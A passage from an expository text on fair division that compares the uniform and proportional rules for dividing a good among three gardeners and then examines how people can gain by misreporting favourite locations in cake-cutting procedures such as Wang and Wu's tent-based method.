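where $\lambda$ is the common limit that makes the shares add up to the total. Here $0.2+\lambda+\lambda=1$, so the limit is 0.4 and the shares are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The proportional rule divides every ideal by 1.4, which gives 0.143, 0.357 and 0.5.

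Bob gets less than he wants under both rules. The table shows what he would get by reporting other amounts while Alice and Carl stay honest.

| Bob's report | Bob's share, uniform rule | Bob's share, proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (the truth) | 0.4 | 0.357 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.526 |

The proportional and uniform rules are both own-peak monotone, since Bob's share never falls as his report rises. But under the proportional rule he can get exactly 0.5, his ideal amount, by reporting 0.9, while under the uniform rule no report gets him more than 0.4.

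### Why a truthful share is a median

The uniform column rises one for one between 0.1 and 0.4 and is flat everywhere else. Every truthful rule produces this shape if a person's share depends only on the ideal amount in their own report. With the other people's reports fixed, let $g(p)$ be Bob's share when he reports $p$. Then there are two limits $a\le b$, which depend only on the others' reports, such that

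$$g(p)=\operatorname{median}\{p,a,b\}.$$

The proof uses a fact that Arribillaga and colleagues record for a large family of truthful rules: the share a person gets by being honest always falls between their ideal and anything they could get by lying. Suppose Bob's ideal is $p$ and some lie would get him a larger amount $y$. His honest share can't be more than $y$, because $y$ would then be closer to his ideal on the same side, and he would lie. It also can't be less than $p$, because the rule looks only at his ideal and would give the same share to a Bob who minds having too little far more than having too much. That Bob would prefer $y$ and lie. If $y$ is smaller than $p$, the same argument works in reverse, and if $y$ equals $p$, honesty must get him exactly $p$.

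Now let $a=g(0)$ and $b=g(1)$, where 1 is the total. If Bob's ideal is 0, his honest share lies between 0 and every amount he could get, so $a$ is the smallest amount he could get. Likewise, $b$ is the largest. That leaves three cases:

- If $a\le p\le b$, his share lies between $p$ and $a$ and also between $p$ and $b$, so it must be $p$.
- If $p<a$, his share lies between $p$ and $a$. Nothing below $a$ is available, so he gets $a$.
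- If $p>b$, he gets $b$ for the same reason.

Conversely, if the limits don't depend on Bob's report, an honest report gets him the amount between $a$ and $b$ that is closest to his ideal, and he can't do better. In the example, Bob's limits are 0.1 and 0.4, Alice's are 0 and 1/3, and Carl's are 0.25 and 0.4.

The flat parts protect against exaggeration. Bob would like more than 0.4, but raising his report above that doesn't change his share. Own-peak monotonicity doesn't require flat parts, so the proportional rule can satisfy it even though Bob's share keeps growing as he reports more. Under a truthful rule of this kind, a person's share can rise with their report only while they are getting exactly what they reported.

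The formula covers every rule that is both truthful and efficient, because under such a rule the ideal is the only part of a person's report that can affect their own share. Suppose Bob could get two different shares by reporting two different preferences with the same ideal. Switching between these reports wouldn't turn a shortage into a surplus, so both shares would be on the same side of his ideal. He would prefer the closer one whichever preference was true, so he would lie if the truth got him the other. The formula deals only with the size of a piece of cake, and preferences about its location are a separate problem.

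### Why the uniform rule stands alone

Sprumont proved that the uniform rule is the only efficient and truthful rule that is also anonymous, meaning that swapping people's names swaps their shares. Stephen Ching later showed that anonymity can be replaced with a weaker condition, that people with the same preferences are equally satisfied with their shares. An efficient rule must then give these people equal amounts, because their shares are on the same side of the same ideal.

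Thomson (2014) outlines Ching's proof in *Fully allocating a commodity among agents with single-peaked preferences*, and the three gardeners can illustrate it. Suppose a rule with these properties gave Alice 0.2, Bob 0.3 and Carl 0.5. Bob has less than his ideal, so 0.3 must be his upper limit, and he would still get 0.3 if he had Carl's preferences. But the rule would then have to give Carl 0.3 as well, leaving Alice 0.4, twice her ideal even though land is short.

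If the rule gave Bob 0.45 and Carl 0.35 instead, reaching the contradiction would take one more step. If Bob had Carl's preferences, he and Carl would each get at least 0.45, leaving Alice at most 0.1. That is below her ideal, so she would still get at most 0.1 if she had Carl's preferences too. But three people with the same preferences must each get a third.

The general proof repeats this step. It finds somebody whose share differs from what the uniform rule would give them, and replaces their preferences with those of the person with the highest ideal. A difference remains after each replacement. In the end everyone has the same preferences, so both rules must split the good equally, which means there can't have been a difference to begin with.

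None of the three conditions is redundant. An equal split is truthful and treats people alike, but it is inefficient because it gives Alice more land than she wants and Bob and Carl less. The proportional rule is efficient and treats people alike, but it rewards exaggeration. A sequential priority rule lets people take their ideal amounts in a set order until the good runs out, and gives any excess to the last person. It is efficient and truthful, but it does not treat people alike. Alice, Bob and Carl get 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 if they choose in that order, and 0, 0.3 and 0.7 if the order is reversed.

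Averaging the priority rules over all six orders doesn't solve the problem. The averaged rule gives shares of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 and is efficient and anonymous, so by Sprumont's theorem it can't be truthful. If Bob reports 0.8, his average share rises to 0.483, which is much closer to his ideal. If the organiser instead drew one order at random and followed it, Bob wouldn't want to misreport, provided he judged his report under each order separately.

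The uniform rule is also envy-free. In a shortage, anyone who gets less than their ideal already has the largest share. Other efficient divisions can be envy-free too, but whether they are depends on more than people's ideals. Suppose Bob dislikes excess land so much that he prefers 0.2 hectares to 0.6. Giving Alice 0.2, Bob 0.2 and Carl 0.6 is then efficient and leaves nobody envious. But if Bob's ideal stays at 0.5 and he comes to prefer 0.6 to 0.2, he will envy Carl. Thomson uses this argument to show that the uniform rule is the only efficient and envy-free rule based solely on the ideals.

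The uniform rule makes amounts as equal as efficiency allows, but it doesn't equalise how far people fall short of their ideals. Alice therefore gets everything she wants, while Carl gets only four-sevenths of his ideal. Thomson acknowledges that one might object to this. Someone who thinks Carl's larger ideal gives him a stronger claim may prefer the proportional rule, but that rule gives him a reason to overstate his ideal.

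### When some people have stronger claims

Equal treatment isn't always appropriate, because the gardeners may differ in seniority or may already have used parts of the plot. In *Strategy-Proof Allotment Rules*, Barberà, Jackson and Neme (1997) found a large family of rules, called sequential allotment rules, for such cases.

Each rule starts with two divisions of the total, one for shortages and one for surpluses, which can be the same. Suppose the starting division is 0.5 for Alice, 0.3 for Bob and 0.2 for Carl. There is a shortage, so anyone whose ideal is no more than their starting amount gets their ideal amount and leaves. Alice takes 0.2, which frees 0.3. The rule adds this to the amounts guaranteed to Bob and Carl. If it splits the 0.3 equally, their guarantees rise to 0.45 and 0.35. Both still want more, but no land remains, so these are their final shares.

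In a surplus, the process runs the other way. Anyone who wants at least their starting amount gets their ideal, and the others' guarantees fall. If the two starting divisions are the same, everyone's final share lies between their starting amount and their ideal, so nobody ends up worse off. The uniform rule is the case where everyone starts with an equal share and the guarantees change by equal amounts.

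If the starting divisions differ, some people have extra power. Suppose Alice starts with the whole hectare in a shortage and with nothing in a surplus. She can then have any amount she likes, whatever the others report. The sequential priority rules belong to the family because they can be built from starting divisions like these.

The guarantees can't move in arbitrary ways. They must never fall as a shortage is resolved, or rise as a surplus is. This is where a condition called replacement monotonicity comes in. If a change in Bob's report leaves him with at least as much as before, it must leave nobody else with more:

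$$x_i(R_i',R_{-i})\ge x_i(R_i,R_{-i})\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_j(R_i',R_{-i})\le x_j(R_i,R_{-i})\ \text{ for all } j\ne i,$$

where $R_i$ and $R_i'$ are two possible reports by person $i$ and $R_{-i}$ is everyone else's reports. It follows that Bob can't move land between Alice and Carl while keeping his own share the same. Barberà and colleagues proved that the sequential allotment rules are exactly the rules that are truthful, efficient and replacement monotone.

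The condition concerns amounts, whereas preference-replacement solidarity concerns how well off people are. The proportional rule therefore satisfies the condition even in the earlier working-hours example, where solidarity fails. For efficient rules, the condition is equivalent to the one-sided form of solidarity.

Replacement monotonicity is neither sufficient nor necessary for truthfulness. The proportional rule satisfies it here but isn't truthful. Arribillaga and colleagues describe a truthful rule that violates it. The rule divides two indivisible units, and Alice always gets her ideal amount. If she takes nothing, Bob chooses next, and otherwise Carl does. Suppose Bob and Carl both want two units. When Alice's ideal changes from zero to one, Bob drops from two to zero and Carl rises from zero to one. Nobody can gain by lying, and the rule is efficient, but it violates replacement monotonicity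 because Alice and Carl both gain while Bob loses.

### Making honesty obvious

A truthful rule is of limited use if people can't see that it is truthful. Bob has to understand that 0.5 is his best report whatever Alice and Carl report. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, called obvious strategy-proofness. A rule meets it if people can play the rule as a step-by-step game in which the worst outcome that can follow an honest move is at least as good as the best outcome that can follow a dishonest one.

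Arribillaga and colleagues proved that every sequential allotment rule meets this standard. They did so by constructing a suitable game for each rule. Their proof covers goods that come in indivisible units, which avoids the technical problems of games with a continuum of moves.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carl must divide 12 equal plots and want 2, 6 and 8 of them. The uniform rule gives them 2, 5 and 5. The game reaches the same result without asking anyone for their ideal:

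| Offers | Answers | Amounts so far (Alice, Bob, Carl) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 plots to each | Alice asks for less, Bob and Carl ask for more | 4, 4, 4 |
| 3 to Alice, 5 to Bob | Alice asks for less, Bob asks for more | 3, 5, 4 |
| 2 to Alice, 5 to Carl | Alice accepts, Carl asks for more | 2, 5, 5 |

The game ends here because nobody still wants less. At the start, Bob is sure of 4 plots. If he asks for more, he keeps at least 4. If he accepts 4 or asks for less, he can't end up with more than 4. He doesn't need to know what the others want, and he never has to plan more than one move ahead.

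In games for other sequential rules, some people can secure any amount within a range, and they choose first. The others then say whether they want more or less than they are offered, and plots pass one at a time from those who want less to those who want more. Each person's offer moves only towards their ideal and never past it, so asking honestly is safe.

Replacement monotonicity guarantees that such a game exists, but it isn't necessary. For example, the two-unit rule in which Alice's choice decides who goes next is not replacement monotonic, but it is obviously strategy-proof because each person takes their best available amount on their turn.

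### Side deals and mutual lies

Under the uniform rule, no group can lie together to help one member without hurting another, as long as everyone keeps the share the rule gives them. If people can exchange land afterwards, this no longer holds. Alice already has her ideal of 0.2. If she reports 1, each gardener gets a third of a hectare. She can keep 0.2 and pass the remaining 0.133 to Bob, who then has 0.467 instead of 0.4, while Carl's share drops from 0.4 to 0.333.

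Alice has helped Bob but gained nothing herself. A rule is bribe-proof if no such deal can make every liar strictly better off while leaving their partners no worse off. Thomson reports a proof by Jordi Massó and Alejandro Neme that a rule is bribe-proof against groups of any size exactly when it is efficient, truthful and satisfies a weak form of replacement monotonicity. The uniform rule is therefore bribe-proof, but Alice can still help Bob because they are friends or because he pays her in something other than land.

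Truthfulness also means only that honesty is never a mistake, so people can still settle on a bad outcome. Suppose Alice and Bob divide 1 hectare under the uniform rule, with ideals of 0.2 and 0.8, so both could have exactly what they want. If both report 0.5, each gets half, and neither can change this alone. If only Alice switches to the truth, there is a surplus, and the lower limit still gives her 0.5. If only Bob switches, there is a shortage, and the upper limit keeps him at 0.5.

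Under the proportional rule, by contrast, honesty is unsafe, but lying can lead to a good outcome. With the three gardeners, suppose Bob and Carl both report 1, the most they can. Alice then reports 0.5, and the proportional rule gives her $0.5/2.5=0.2$ and the others 0.4 each. Nobody can do better by changing only their own report, and the division is the same as under the uniform rule with honest reports.

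Thomson proved that this is no coincidence. Every Nash equilibrium under a symmetrised proportional rule gives the uniform division for people's true preferences. In a surplus, this rule proportionally scales the gaps between each person's ideal and the whole good. The equilibrium result also holds for a rule that makes everyone's distance from their ideal as equal as possible. This supports the uniform rule even for someone with another idea of fairness, because manipulation may produce the uniform division anyway. Still, Alice has to guess how much the others will exaggerate before she can work out that 0.5 is the right lie, whereas under the uniform rule she can simply report 0.2.

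The ordinary proportional rule doesn't have this property. Suppose Alice's ideal is 0.1 and Bob's is 0.6, so the uniform rule would give them 0.4 and 0.6. If both report 0, the proportional rule splits the hectare equally. If only one of them then switches to a positive report, that person gets the whole hectare. Alice prefers 0.5 to the whole hectare, and if Bob does too, neither gains by changing their report alone.

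### When the total or the group changes

The uniform rule also emerges from conditions that don't mention lying at all. As the total grows, it treats the three gardeners like this:

| Total | Alice (ideal 0.2) | Bob (ideal 0.5) | Carl (ideal 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

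People here don't always want more land, so Thomson defines resource monotonicity by the replacement principle, which requires everyone to gain together or lose together whenever the total changes. The uniform rule violates this principle. When the total rises from 1.0 to 1.7 hectares, Bob and Carl get their ideal amounts, but Alice has to take 0.3 hectares she doesn't want.

If a rule guarantees everyone a share at least as good as an equal split, it can't always prevent an increase in the total from helping one person and hurting another. Suppose Alice's ideal is 1 hectare and Bob's is 3. If they divide 2 hectares, an equal split gives Alice exactly her ideal, so the rule must give her 1, and Bob gets the other. If they divide 6 hectares, an equal split gives Bob exactly his ideal, so each must get 3, which is better for Bob but worse for Alice.

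Population monotonicity fails in the same way. Suppose Alice, Bob and four people with the same ideal as Alice divide 6 hectares. Everyone except Bob ideally wants 1 hectare, which is an equal share, so all six get 1. If the other four leave, Alice and Bob must get 3 each, and again Bob gains while Alice loses. Thomson shows that envy-free rules can't satisfy either condition, whether or not they are efficient.

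In both examples a shortage turns into a surplus, and Alice has to take land that Bob was glad to have. Thomson therefore weakens the conditions so that they apply only when the total stays on the same side of the sum of the ideals. One-sided resource monotonicity requires that everyone gain or lose together when, for example, a shortage becomes less severe but remains a shortage. The uniform rule satisfies this condition because its upper limit rises with the total and nobody's share goes past their ideal. The proportional rule also satisfies it.

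These one-sided conditions single out the uniform rule once we add a requirement of fairness:

| Fairness requirement | One-sided condition | Also needed | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free and efficient | Resource monotonicity | For each person, some amount above the ideal is as bad as nothing | Thomson |
| Envy-free and efficient | Population monotonicity | The same, and replication invariance | Thomson |
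| Envy-free and efficient | Preference-replacement solidarity | Replication invariance | Thomson |
| At least as good as an equal split | Resource monotonicity | Consistency | Tayfun Sönmez |
| At least as good as an equal split | Population monotonicity | Consistency and replication invariance | Tayfun Sönmez |

Replication invariance means that if we copy every person the same number of times and enlarge the total in proportion, each copy gets the same share as the original. Consistency, defined earlier, concerns what happens when people leave with their shares.

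Thomson's three proofs start from an envy-free and efficient division that isn't uniform, such as the earlier one that gives Alice 0.2, Bob 0.2 and Carl 0.6. Bob doesn't envy Carl, but only because he finds 0.6 too much. He would envy Carl if Carl's share were ever between 0.2 and some larger amount.

To use resource monotonicity, we shrink the total to zero. In a shortage, no one's share rises as the total falls, so no share can drop by more than the total does. Carl's share therefore falls continuously from 0.6 to zero and must pass through the gap. Bob's share has not risen by then, so he is at least as ready to envy Carl as before.

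For population monotonicity, we start with many copies of the three people and then add more people like Carl, one by one. Each newcomer takes so little from each of the existing Carls that the share they each get can't jump across the gap. It must stay above the gap, because otherwise somebody like Bob would be envious. But with their shares staying that large, the Carls would eventually need more land than there is.

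The argument for preference-replacement solidarity starts by copying each person once. Bob's copy then keeps his ideal of 0.5 but minds excess less, so he now prefers 0.6 to 0.2. Solidarity requires all the others to gain together or lose together. Bob and his copy still have the same ideal, so they must get equal amounts, and the copy's share moves with everyone else's. The total hasn't changed, so no share can have moved. But Bob's copy now envies Carl.

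Sönmez's result for resource monotonicity needs neither envy-freeness nor efficiency. In the two-person case, suppose Alice and Bob, with ideals of 0.2 and 0.5, divide 0.4 hectares, and each must get something at least as good as an equal split. An equal split gives Alice her ideal, so each gets 0.2. If the total rises to 0.6, Bob must get something at least as good as 0.3, so he gains. By resource monotonicity, Alice then can't lose, so she must keep her ideal of 0.2. Bob gets the other 0.4, as under the uniform rule. In a larger group, consistency requires every pair to divide their combined land this way, and only the uniform division does that for all pairs at once.

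The proportional rule shows that solidarity alone doesn't make honesty safe. It satisfies all three one-sided conditions, but Bob can get his ideal by reporting 0.9. The missing condition is envy-freeness. When everyone is honest, Carl gets 0.5, exactly the amount Bob wants.

If we require truthfulness directly and drop fairness, many rules remain. Hervé Moulin identified all the rules that are efficient, truthful, consistent and one-sided resource monotone. In a shortage, each rule increases shares along a path fixed in advance, and a person's share stops growing once it reaches their ideal. The rule uses a separate path for surpluses. The uniform rule follows the path on which all shares grow equally, and a priority rule follows one on which people are served in turn.

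### More than one peak, or more than one good

All these results depend on single-peaked preferences. Suppose Bob wants 0.6 hectares for a market garden, or failing that 0.2 for a vegetable patch, and has no use for anything in between. If Alice and Carl report 0.2 and 0.7, his limits are still 0.1 and 0.4. If he honestly reports 0.6, he gets 0.4, which he can't use, so he would rather report 0.2. The upper limit makes honesty safe only for someone who, when their ideal is above the limit, prefers the limit to any smaller amount available.

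A truthful and efficient rule that treats equals alike still exists even if some people are equally happy with any amount in some range, as long as they like amounts less the further they are outside it. Thomson reports that Ching and Shigehiro Serizawa proved no such rule exists for any larger class of preferences that contains all the single-peaked ones, if the total can vary and preferences are continuous.

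*Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (2025) proves that if people can have any preferences over amounts, no efficient and truthful rule guarantees everyone a share at least as good as an equal split. With two people, choosing Alice's amount also fixes Bob's, so the problem is like a vote on a single number. Both that paper and *Not obviously manipulable allotment rules* study a less demanding standard, under which a rule has to prevent only obvious manipulation.

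With two goods, a truthful rule can miss trades that would benefit everyone, even when each person has a clear ideal amount of each good. Suppose Alice and Bob divide 1 hectare of land and 1 unit of irrigation water, and each would ideally have all of both. Applying the uniform rule to each good separately is truthful and gives each of them half the land and half the water. But if Alice cares mostly about land and Bob mostly about water, both would gain from a swap. To find such swaps, a rule would have to use people's reports of how much land they would give up for water. This is the same problem as dividing a cake with two uniform parts, and people could exaggerate here as Bob did there.

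Chatterji, Massó and Serizawa (2025), in *On strategy-proofness and the salience of single-peakedness in a private goods allotment*, suppose that each person is entitled to a certain amount of every good. No rule can then be truthful and efficient while giving everyone something at least as good as their entitlement. They replace efficiency with a weaker condition, same-sidedness, which requires that for each good, nobody gets more than their ideal amount in a shortage or less than it in a surplus. With one good and single-peaked preferences, this is the same as efficiency, but with several goods it allows the half-and-half division of land and water. Thomson reports that the uniform rule, applied good by good, is the only truthful and envy-free rule that satisfies same-sidedness.

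Chatterji and colleagues then ask what preferences must look like for a truthful rule to exist, rather than assuming they are single-peaked. They require the rule to use only people's ideals, be same-sided and respect entitlements. They also require the set of possible preferences to be varied enough for truthfulness to constrain the rule.

The uniform rule for dividing a single good shows how the answer arises. Suppose Alice and Bob are each entitled to 0.5 hectares, and Alice's ideal is 0.2. If Bob reports 0.7, Alice gets 0.3 by reporting honestly and 0.4 by reporting 0.4, so she will lie unless she likes 0.3 at least as much as 0.4. If Bob reports 0.2, she gets 0.5 by reporting honestly and 0.8 by reporting 0.8, so she will lie unless she likes 0.5 at least as much as 0.8.

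Her preferences must therefore decline from her ideal to her entitlement, and she can't prefer anything beyond her entitlement to the entitlement. Her preferences are otherwise unrestricted. For example, she may prefer 0.8 to 0.6, because an honest report never gets her more than 0.5.

With several goods, a person's ideal and entitlement mark opposite corners of a box. Inside the box, moving closer to the ideal in some goods without moving away from it in any can't make the person worse off. A bundle outside the box can't be better than the nearest bundle inside it. If Alice's ideal is 0.2 hectares of land and 0.3 units of water, and she is entitled to 0.5 of each, then 0.8 of land with 0.4 of water can't be better for her than 0.5 of land with 0.4 of water. Chatterji and colleagues also prove the converse, that if everyone's preferences have this form, a truthful rule with the other properties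 exists.

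## What can a person gain by misreporting a favourite location on the cake?

Under the uniform rule, Bob can't gain by overstating his ideal amount, because his share stops growing once his report passes the limit. If he instead reports a favourite location, meaning the part of the cake he likes most, he still wants as much cake as he can get. He therefore gains from any report that moves a cut in his favour, however much he already has.

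### Tents and an envy-free procedure

In 2019 Chenhao Wang and Xiaoying Wu proposed an envy-free procedure for people with favourite locations. They used the tent-shaped densities described earlier, which fall in a straight line from the peak to zero on both sides. If a tent of height $h$ and slope $k$ lies wholly inside the cake, it extends $h/k$ to each side of its peak and has an area of $h^2/k$. The whole cake is worth 1 to each person, so $h=\sqrt{k}$. For example, a tent with slope 16 has height 4 and extends 0.25 each way. The outermost stretch of length $d$ at either end of this tent is worth $8d^2$ if $d$ is at most 0.25.

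Each person answers only two cut questions. A tent has three unknowns (the location of its peak, its height and its slope), but because the total value is 1, the location and slope determine the height. If the tent lies inside the cake, for example, the point with half the value to its left is the peak, and the point with an eighth of the value to its left is halfway between the tent's left end and the peak.

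The procedure then marks every peak and every point where a tent reaches zero. Between neighbouring marks, everyone's density is a straight line. The procedure cuts each of these intervals into $2n$ pieces of equal length and gives person $i$ the pieces numbered $i$ and $2n+1-i$. With three people, the first gets pieces 1 and 6, the second gets 2 and 5, and the third gets 3 and 4. Because each person's density has a constant slope within an interval, each person values all the pairs there equally, as in the two-person division that Chen and colleagues use for their random draw. Everyone therefore values every share at exactly $1/n$ of the cake, and nobody is envious.

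### What the procedure wastes

Exact equality can leave both people with less than they could have had. Suppose Alice's peak is at 0.25 and Bob's is at 0.75, both with slope 16. Her tent covers the left half of the cake and his covers the right half, so each could receive a value of 1. The procedure instead gives each of them half of both tents, so both get 0.5.

Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the procedure can waste up to $(n-1)/n$ of the achievable average value. The average under the procedure is always $1/n$, and no division can have an average above 1. The loss is therefore largest when no two people's tents overlap. With ten such people, the loss is 90%.

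Bhardwaj and colleagues show that when all the tents have the same slope, a division is Pareto efficient exactly when it is non-wasteful and peak-preserving. Non-wasteful means that nobody gets cake that is worthless to them but valuable to someone else, and peak-preserving means that people's shares follow the order of their peaks from left to right.

The order matters because of how two equal tents compare. Suppose Alice's peak is to the left of Bob's. Wherever both value the cake, the ratio of Bob's density to Alice's rises from left to right:

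- To the left of both peaks, the two densities rise at the same rate, which is a larger percentage increase for Bob because his density is lower there.
- Between the peaks, Bob's density rises while Alice's falls.
- To the right of both peaks, the two densities fall at the same rate, which is a larger percentage loss for Alice.

So if Alice held a sliver to the right of one of Bob's, they could swap suitable amounts and both gain. If all her cake is to the left of his, she can only swap cake that suits her better for cake that suits him better, so they can't both gain.

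When the slopes differ, an efficient division need not follow the order of the peaks. Suppose Alice's steep tent runs from 0.3 to 0.5, with a peak at 0.4, while Bob's covers the whole cake, with a peak at 0.5. Giving Alice the stretch from 0.3 to 0.5 and Bob the rest is efficient. Alice gets 1 and Bob gets 0.68, but Bob's share lies on both sides of hers. If Alice instead got everything up to 0.5, she would gain nothing from the stretch from 0 to 0.3, which is worth 0.18 to Bob.

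### Three alternatives

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose simple alternatives that achieve either envy-freeness or Pareto efficiency. We can reduce the waste and keep envy-freeness by sharing each interval only among the people who value it. If $m$ people value an interval, we cut it into $2m$ pieces instead of $2n$, and each of them gets exactly $1/m$ of its value. Everyone does at least as well as under Wang and Wu's procedure.

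The utilitarian mechanism maximises the sum of people's values. With equal tents, each point of the cake goes to the person whose peak is nearest, so the cuts fall midway between neighbouring peaks. For two people whose tents lie inside the cake, this is the same as the procedure that *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* calls cut-middle, which cuts halfway between their halving points. The result is efficient, but someone with close neighbours on both sides may get very little. If three people with slope 16 have peaks at 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, the middle person gets a piece they value at only 0.19, well below a third.

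The leftmost-leaves mechanism protects everyone's proportional share. In the first round, everyone marks the point where the stretch from the left end is worth $1/n$ of the cake to them. The person with the leftmost mark takes the stretch up to that mark and leaves. The others repeat this with the remaining cake, each marking off $1/k$ of its value to them when $k$ people are left, and the last person gets what is left. When everyone is honest, the result is the same as in the Dubins–Spanier moving-knife protocol, but people mark the cake simultaneously instead of waiting for a knife to reach them. For two people, the mechanism is the mirror image of the rightmost-mark rule.

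The leftmost-leaves rule can be wasteful. When Alice's peak is at 0.25 and Bob's is at 0.75, Alice gets the stretch from 0 to 0.25, and Bob gets the cake under the other half of her tent, which is worthless to him.

If Alice's peak is at 0.4 and Bob's is at 0.6, both with slope 16, the mechanisms give these values:

| Mechanism | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wu's procedure | 0.50 | 0.50 |
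| The same, sharing each interval only among those who value it | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Leftmost leaves | 0.50 | 0.98 |

### Moving towards a rival

Wang and Wu and Bhardwaj and colleagues study fairness and efficiency, not misreporting. The calculations that follow are original illustrations, not published results.

Keep the peaks at 0.4 and 0.6, and suppose that the slope is known to be 16, so people report only their peaks. The person whose reported peak is further left gets everything to the left of the cut, and the other person gets the rest. Bob is honest, and Alice considers four reports:

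| Alice's reported peak | Utilitarian cut | Alice, Bob | Leftmost-leaves cut | Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (the truth) | 0.5 | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.4 | 0.50, 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.92, 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| 0.59 | 0.595 | 0.98, 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.97, 0.54 |
| 0.61 | 0.605 | 0.02, 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.02, 0.50 |

Under both mechanisms, Alice gains by claiming a favourite spot closer to Bob's. The utilitarian cut moves half as far as her report, and the leftmost-leaves cut moves just as far as her report. But if she claims a spot past 0.6, the mechanism treats her as the person on the right, and she loses almost everything.

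Both mechanisms are own-peak monotone. As Alice's reported peak moves right, neither end of her interval ever moves left, even when her report passes Bob's and her interval jumps from the left side of the cut to the right side. This monotonicity makes the lie profitable, because Alice wants the right end of her piece to be further right and can move it there by moving her report to the right.

Under leftmost leaves, Bob has no such opportunity. Alice's mark determines the cut, so his share is the same for any report to the right of it. If he reports a peak to the left of hers, he gets a smaller piece on a side he likes less. He is like someone who has reached the upper limit under the uniform rule. Under the utilitarian mechanism, he can pull the cut towards Alice just as she can pull it towards him. If both report 0.5, the cut returns to 0.5, and both get 0.82, as they would by reporting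 honestly.

With full knowledge, neither person would stop at a partial exaggeration, because as long as their reports differ, either can gain by moving their report closer to the other's. If Alice gets the left piece in a tie, the Nash equilibria are those where both report the same point, anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the cake is cut there. All these divisions are envy-free and efficient, but Alice's value ranges from 0.5 to 0.98.

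Throwing away cake that nobody claims would reduce the gain from lying under the utilitarian mechanism. If Alice reports 0.5, her reported tent starts at 0.25, so she would lose the stretch from 0.15 to 0.25, which is worth 0.08 to her. Her value would fall from 0.92 to 0.84, still more than the 0.82 she gets by reporting truthfully. Her best report would be 0.46, for a value of 0.856.

The gain can be larger when the tents are further apart. With peaks at 0.25 and 0.75, an honest Alice gets 0.5 under leftmost leaves, but she can get her whole tent by reporting 0.6. For two people, leftmost leaves gives the same division as the Even–Paz protocol. Menon and Larson found that a lie can gain up to half of the cake's value under that protocol. They also found a small modification that keeps it proportional and reduces the largest possible gain for two people to a quarter.

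### What Alice needs to know

Suppose Alice's true peak is 0.4 and she decides to report 0.5 without knowing where Bob's is. Her value then depends on his peak:

| Bob's peak | Utilitarian: truth | Utilitarian: lie | Leftmost leaves: truth | Leftmost leaves: lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.755 | 0.595 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.45 | 0.595 | 0.245 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

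To gain by misreporting under the utilitarian mechanism, she must know which side Bob is on and roughly how far away he is. If he is on her left, her lie moves the cut in his favour. If he is between her true peak and her reported one, she ends up on the wrong side of the cut. Under leftmost leaves, only the second case hurts her, because if Bob is on her left, he leaves first with the same piece whether she lies or not.

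To gain the most from either lie, she needs to know Bob's report almost exactly, because her best false report is just short of his. In a laboratory experiment, *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2018) found that people may learn what others will report by dividing similar cakes repeatedly.

### Other shapes and other cuts

The sides of the tents don't have to be straight. In *Fair Cake Division Under Monotone Likelihood Ratios*, Barman and Rathi (2020) consider people whose densities are bell curves of equal spread, each centred on that person's favourite point. More generally, they assume that people can be ordered so that the ratio of each person's density to the previous person's never falls from left to right. Equal tents also have this property, which is why the order of their peaks mattered.

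They find an envy-free division into single intervals by placing the cuts so that each person except the last is indifferent between their own piece and the next one to the right. The rising ratios ensure that nobody envies anyone further away either. The exact cuts may be at irrational points, so their algorithm approximates them to any chosen precision.

For two people, Barman and Rathi's condition puts the cut at the left person's halving point, as leftmost leaves does. If Alice is on the left and her valuation is a bell curve centred on her favourite point, she can again gain by reporting a point closer to Bob's.

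A better choice of cut cannot remove the problem in general, either. Bhattacharya and Khare's impossibility theorem applies to tents that are positive across the whole cake, such as those with slope 1 and a peak at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. These three tents have different halving points. If each person might have any of them, no rule that gives each person one interval can be truthful, envy-free and efficient.

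### Hiding a peak

Wang and Wu's procedure gives people separate pieces, but a person can still gain by telling a lie that removes a mark. Suppose Alice is person 1 and her density falls steadily from 2 at the left end of the cake to 0 at the right end. Bob is person 2, and his density is a tent over the whole cake with a peak of height 2 at 0.5.

If both are honest, the procedure marks Bob's peak and divides each half of the cake into four equal pieces. Alice gets the outer two pieces of each half, and Bob gets the inner two. His share runs from 0.125 to 0.375 and from 0.625 to 0.875, and is worth 0.5 to him.

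If Bob copies Alice's report, his report no longer marks his peak, so the whole cake becomes a single interval. He gets the middle two quarters, from 0.25 to 0.75, which are worth 0.75 to him because his true peak lies in the middle of them. Alice still gets exactly 0.5 by her own valuation, because her density is a straight line on the whole cake. Anyone who reports honestly gets exactly $1/n$ by their own valuation, whatever the others report.

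Bob can choose his lie without knowing the other person's report, which Alice could not do under the other mechanisms. If his tent runs from $a$ to $b$, he can report a peak at $a$ and a slope gentle enough to reach zero at $b$. This keeps the marks at both ends of his tent but removes the one at his peak. In the example, $a=0$ and $b=1$, so this report happens to be the same as Alice's.

Bob gets the middle half of each interval. If an interval contains his peak, that half is worth more than half of the interval's value to him. On every other interval, he gets exactly half the value. The lie therefore never leaves him worse off than honesty, and it leaves him better off unless one of Alice's marks falls exactly on his peak. To use this lie, he only needs to know that he is person 2.

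He can gain even more by hiding the ends of his tent too, but this is risky. Suppose his tent runs from 0.3 to 0.7, with a peak at 0.5. The table shows his value for three reports and two possible densities for Alice:

| Bob's report | Alice's density falls steadily across the cake | Alice's tent covers the whole cake, with a peak at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.50 | 0.50 |
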